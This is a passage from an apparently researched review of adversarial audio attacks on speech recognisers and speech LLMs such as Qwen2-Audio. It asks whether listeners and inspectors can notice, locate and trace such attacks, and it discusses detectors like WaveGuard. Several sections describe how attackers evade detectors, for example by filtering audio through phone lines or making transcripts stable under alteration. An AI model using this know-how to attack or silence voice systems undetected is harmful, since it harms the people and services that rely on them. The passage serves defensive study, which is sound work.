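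Chen and colleagues come closest to describing a tonal sound. They say the artefacts of additive attacks often resemble electronic noise, which could include a whine or a buzz. But they also call the artefacts irregular, which doesn't fit a tone that stays at one frequency.

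## Can a person nearby, or someone checking recordings, recognise and trace an attack?

To trace an attack, somebody has to hear a sound, find it odd, locate its source, and connect that source with an attack and the person behind it. We can infer little about one step from evidence about the one before it. In *SirenAttack*, for example, many participants heard noise but few attributed it to the recordings.

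If people drop out at each step, few may be left at the end. Suppose 90% of the people in a room hear a hiss, 10% of those find it odd, 50% of those locate the loudspeaker, and 10% of those suspect an attack. Fewer than one person in 200 would complete all four steps. These percentages are invented, because the experiments described so far didn't ask anybody to find a loudspeaker or identify an attacker.

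A bystander usually hears the sound once, over other noise, but can look around for the loudspeaker. Someone checking recordings can replay the file and examine its spectrogram. They have to trace it through the account or device that sent it.

### Locating a hiss

People locate a sound partly by comparing what each ear hears. A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly earlier and is usually louder there. The head and body also change the sound's spectrum depending on its direction. A hiss contains many frequencies, so it provides all of these cues.

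*Sound source localization* (Yost, 2013) tested listeners in a room with almost no echo. They heard sounds lasting a fifth of a second and named which of six loudspeakers had played each one. The root-mean-square error was about 20 degrees for pure tones and about 6 degrees for noise two octaves wide. With a loudspeaker 3 metres away, that is about 1.1 metres and 0.3 metres to one side. *The interference of tinnitus on sound localization was related to the type* found a smaller gap between pure tones and spoken syllables, with average errors of 11.8 and 7.1 degrees among 40 listeners without tinnitus.

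In a later experiment, Yost found that listeners' accuracy in locating a noise depended on its bandwidth but not on its overall level or duration. A quiet hiss in a quiet place may therefore be as easy to locate as a loud one.

Echoes make it harder to locate a sound. Rakerd and Hartmann, in *Localization of noise in a reverberant environment*, tested seven people in a room where sound took four seconds to fade by 60 dB. Listeners were most accurate when white noise started abruptly, less accurate when it faded in over two seconds, and least accurate when another noise hid its start. They were also less accurate at 6 metres than at 3. In a second experiment, four of the listeners could turn their heads and bodies, which reduced the error by at least one degree in 10 of 12 comparisons. A bystander can also turn this way, as well as walk around.

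Background noise can stop people from locating a sound they can still hear. According to research cited in *Relating Approach-to-Target and Detection Tasks in Animal Psychoacoustics*, people locate broadband sounds about as well as usual until the sound is only 0 to 6 dB stronger than the noise. Below that, accuracy falls even though the sound should still be easy to detect. A perturbation much weaker than its carrier could easily be in this range.

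### Locating a steady tone

A tone gives listeners fewer cues to its location than a sound with many frequencies. *Broad generalisation of the ventriloquism aftereffect across sound frequencies* (2026) reports that people placed narrowband sounds about 29% too far to the side, so a source at 30 degrees would seem to be at about 39. Listeners are also unsure whether such sounds come from in front or behind.

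In a room, echoes strengthen or weaken a steady tone at each ear, as they do at a microphone. *Localization of sound in rooms, II*, a study of 500 Hz tones near a reflecting surface, found that this interference can create large differences in level between the ears. The level also changes over short distances. At 1,600 Hz, the wavelength is about 21 cm, so a loud spot and a quiet one can be as little as 5 cm apart. Walking towards where the tone sounds louder may therefore not lead to the loudspeaker.

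An abrupt start makes a sound easier to locate in a room because the direct sound arrives before the echoes, and the auditory system gives these first moments extra weight. Wagenaars (1990), in *Localization of Sound in a Room with Reflecting Walls*, placed listeners in a typical living room at the centre of two rings of loudspeakers, 1 and 2 metres away. They located noise, short pulses and music very well. They did reasonably well with tones that started or stopped abruptly, but poorly with tones that took a second to fade in and out. Hartmann (1983), in *Localization of sound in rooms*, found a similar pattern. For sounds without an abrupt start, accuracy improved steadily as the sound's frequencies became more densely packed.

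A tone in an adversarial recording would probably start abruptly with the file, so someone already in the room might locate it. Someone who came in later would hear only the steady part. The start can also mislead people about where a tone is coming from. In the Franssen effect, one loudspeaker plays the first few milliseconds of a tone and another plays the rest. In an echoing room, listeners may keep hearing the tone as if it came from the first loudspeaker for several seconds or more, according to *Sensitivity to an Illusion of Sound Location in Human Auditory Cortex*.

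Some steady tones are easy to locate. Hartmann (1999) recounts that the physicist Lord Rayleigh could easily locate those at 128 and 256 Hz. *Auditory localization*, a 2024 review, cites measurements in which people located sounds best below about 1.5 kHz and above about 5 kHz. The strides of wav2vec 2.0 might produce tones at 1,600 and 3,200 Hz, both in the range between, where people did less well.

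A steady tone could therefore be easier to notice than hiss of the same power but harder to locate, especially in an echoing room. The evidence on noticing and the evidence on locating come from separate experiments with ordinary laboratory sounds. The difference in locating matters less if the same loudspeaker plays the carrier, because people can locate the loudspeaker from the speech or music. It matters more when an attack is noise alone, or when a second loudspeaker plays the perturbation while somebody is talking.

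Finding the loudspeaker doesn't necessarily lead to the attacker, because only the loudspeaker has to be near the victim's device. Yakura and Sakuma's attack also worked when they broadcast it to a portable radio. This weakens the argument in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* that over-the-air attacks carry less risk because the attacker has to be nearby.

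### Plausible is easier than imperceptible

The same 2021 paper makes a broader argument about what an attacker needs. The researchers studied systems that identify speakers by voice, which some banks use to check customers. They distinguish between two properties:

- A recording is imperceptibly altered if people can't tell it from the original under a wide range of listening conditions.
- A recording is plausible if people trained to spot abnormal inputs believe it could have come from an ordinary source, such as a noisy phone line.

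A plausible recording stays plausible after an imperceptible change, but it can also contain noise that everyone hears. The researchers argue that nobody can prove that a change is imperceptible, since this would have to be true for every listener, volume setting and pair of headphones. They also consider imperceptibility unnecessary, because a plausible recording is enough to fool a listener.

Plausibility depends on the setting. A song that hides a spoken command would be strange in a phone call to a bank, but not in a café. The researchers' definition therefore suits an inspector who knows what a service's recordings normally sound like. It is harder to apply to a bystander, who may not expect any particular sound.

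To test plausibility, the researchers recruited 150 online workers and kept the answers of 119 who passed their checks. Each participant heard six labelled examples, then rated 30 clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. The table gives the share of abnormal ratings, with the figure for the plain gradient attack calculated from the other percentages in the paper.

| Type of clip | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
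| Speech with inserted tones | 94% |
| Song hiding a command | 94% |
| Attack imitating another recording's features, amplitude bound 0.1 | 76% |
| Attack that also limits changes to the spectrogram, amplitude bound 0.1 | 62% |
| Plain gradient attack, amplitude bound 0.1 | about 49% |
| Noisy genuine recordings | 46% |
| Randomly chosen genuine recordings | 30% |

The first row is unusually direct evidence that tones can be conspicuous, although the researchers inserted these tones deliberately, at frequencies from 20 to 4,000 Hz, rather than generating them by optimisation. The method was also biased towards a high share of abnormal ratings, because the labelled examples included two attacks with inserted tones and the researchers excluded anyone who rated any of three plain test tones as normal. Even if all 31 excluded workers had called every inserted tone normal, the share of abnormal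 ratings would still be about 75%. But this calculation doesn't correct for the labelled examples, which may have taught people to treat tones as a warning sign.

Noise was a much more ambiguous sign of an attack. Listeners called recordings from the attack that limits spectrogram changes abnormal only 1.3 times as often as they did noisy genuine recordings. The paper gives the attack's rate as 15 percentage points lower, but by its own figures the rate was 15 points higher. The comparison is also rough because it includes only two noisy genuine recordings.

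With an amplitude bound of 0.001, recordings altered by the plain attack or the one that limits spectrogram changes seemed normal almost as often as the cleanest genuine recordings, and at least 13.7 percentage points more often than randomly chosen genuine ones. This is partly because the researchers had chosen recordings with little noise to attack. Ordinary recording noise can therefore raise more suspicion than a weak perturbation, but the perturbation may still add some.

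### Can a hiss pass for a bad line?

In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that their adversarial audio segments "resemble random noise, making them inherently difficult to detect". They put a fixed 3.2-second segment in front of speech to make Qwen2-Audio output nothing. This worked for 99.9% of recordings without an amplitude bound, 98.3% with a bound of 0.02 and 97.2% with a bound of 0.005.

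Ma and colleagues acknowledge that people may notice the version without a bound, but describe the bounded one as effectively undetectable. They report no listening test, and their claim does not distinguish hearing the sound from being suspicious of it. If speech with an RMS level of 0.1 plays at 60 dB, a segment that reaches the 0.02 bound at every sample plays at 46 dB. Nothing in the file masks it, so most people in a quiet room should hear it, and the claim is too strong for this bound. At a bound of 0.005, the level is at most 34 dB, which background noise could hide.

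Their argument is more convincing as a claim about suspicion. People are used to hiss from cheap microphones and poor phone connections, and listeners in Gong and Poellabauer's study judged speech to be natural whether it contained white noise or an adversarial perturbation. A hiss that stops just as somebody starts to speak might seem more unusual than one that continues throughout, but nobody seems to have tested this.

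### Clues in the file

An inspector can look for traces that don't fit the recording's supposed origin. Wideband phone lines usually remove most sound above about 7 kHz, and narrowband lines above about 3.5 kHz, so strong energy between 7 and 8 kHz would be suspicious in a file said to come from a wideband line. Hiss spread evenly from 0 to 8 kHz has an eighth of its energy above 7 kHz. An attacker can remove this clue by sending the altered audio through a real phone line, which filters out those frequencies.

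The 2021 paper tested a filter based on this idea against an attack confined to 7 to 8 kHz. The attack reduced the share of correctly identified speakers to 31%. Removing everything above 7 kHz raised it to 79%, and lowering the cutoff to 6.5 kHz raised it to 92%. The filter should help less against an unconstrained perturbation, which has most of its energy at lower frequencies.

Another check in the paper looks for a mathematical symmetry that the Fourier transform of any real recording must have. It takes one line of code and caught every tested attack that edited the spectrogram directly. It can't detect a waveform perturbation, because adding numbers to the samples preserves the symmetry.

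When the researchers opened an attacked file in Audacity, they saw that parts of the speech were missing and the high frequencies were saturated. The attack removes weak components of the speech instead of adding noise, so the gaps are not typical of additive perturbations. The researchers argue that such traces can confirm an attack when there is already a strong reason for suspicion, such as unusual account activity.

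How strongly a trace suggests an attack depends on how likely an attack was before the trace was found. Suppose a trace is 20 times as common in attacked files as in ordinary ones. If one file in 10,000 is attacked, a file with the trace has only a 0.2% chance of having been attacked. If other evidence already makes an attack as likely as not, the trace raises the probability to 95%.

Attackers can also plan for someone inspecting the recording. The researchers' own attack limited changes to the spectrogram as well as the waveform. Compared with a version without the spectrogram limit, it changed the spectrogram half as much and the waveform 1.25 times as much when both reduced the model's accuracy to 40%. The method needed full access to the target system. When the researchers tried it through a substitute model, it made the spectrogram changes larger.

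### Comparing two transcripts

An automatic detector doesn't need to find an audible trace. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, built one on the idea that an adversarial transcript is fragile. The detector transcribes a recording, alters the audio slightly, transcribes it again and raises an alarm if

(edits needed to turn one transcript into the other) ÷ (length of the longer transcript) > t

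where the edits are single-character changes and t is a threshold chosen in advance. In one example, an attacked recording first produced "browse to evil dot com". After the alteration, the recogniser returned almost exactly what the speaker had said, "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about". The two transcripts have little in common, so the detector raises an alarm.

Hussain and colleagues tested five alterations on 100 original recordings and their attacked versions. The table shows the percentage of recordings that the detector classified correctly.

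| Alteration | Carlini and Wagner | Qin, masked | Qin, built for rooms | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the sampling rate, then restore it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Round the samples to 6 bits | 98.5% | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Weaken low and high frequencies | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Rebuild from a mel spectrogram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Rebuild from a model of the vocal tract | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

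The first three attacks are designed to produce a transcript of a chosen sentence. The universal perturbation only garbles the original words, so the transcripts from before and after the alteration differ less than they do with the other attacks.

Hussain and colleagues also found the masked attack easier to detect than Carlini and Wagner's, because its transcripts changed more. Listeners had reported only slightly more noise in masked recordings than in clean ones, so an attack that people struggle to notice can still be easy for software to detect. However, the two attacks target different recognisers, which could explain part of the difference.

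A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 genuine recordings could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, by the same formula as for small listening tests. Even a rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms per million genuine recordings. Noisy genuine recordings could be especially prone to false alarms, since a small alteration may change their transcripts too.

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make both transcripts contain the chosen sentence. An older detector compared the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole, and other researchers defeated it every time with little added noise. Hussain and colleagues report that their last two alterations, which rebuild the speech, are much harder to defeat, and that getting past the mel version requires clearly audible noise. If that holds for other attacks, the detector would also make attacks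 easier for people to notice.

WaveGuard dates from 2021, and its results don't show how well it would detect attacks on current models. Ordinary noise and compression also caused problems for another detector, the spectral flatness test that Chen, Kim and colleagues tried in 2026.

### From a suspicious file to a person

A detector can flag a recording, but it can't identify who made it. Chen, Kim and colleagues found different energy profiles in the perturbations used against Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, so an inspector with enough examples might be able to guess which model an attacker used. That would hardly narrow the list of suspects if the model is free to download.

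The model's output can be more informative than the sound. If people clearly hear a sentence but the transcript is empty or contains an unrelated command, an inspector has a reason to look further, although ordinary software errors can also cause a mismatch. Some patterns appear only across many recordings. For example, Ma and colleagues made a segment with a bound of 0.02 that silenced Qwen2-Audio for 85% of recordings of women and 13% of recordings of men.

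Reusing a segment could also link separate attacks. The 3.2-second segment contains 51,200 samples, and the correlation between two unrelated stretches of white noise of that length typically has a magnitude of only about 0.004. If two files contain the same segment, the correlation is close to 1. Playback in different rooms would reduce it, but a match between digital files would be strong evidence of a common source. An inspector would still need other records, such as who uploaded the files, to identify the attacker.
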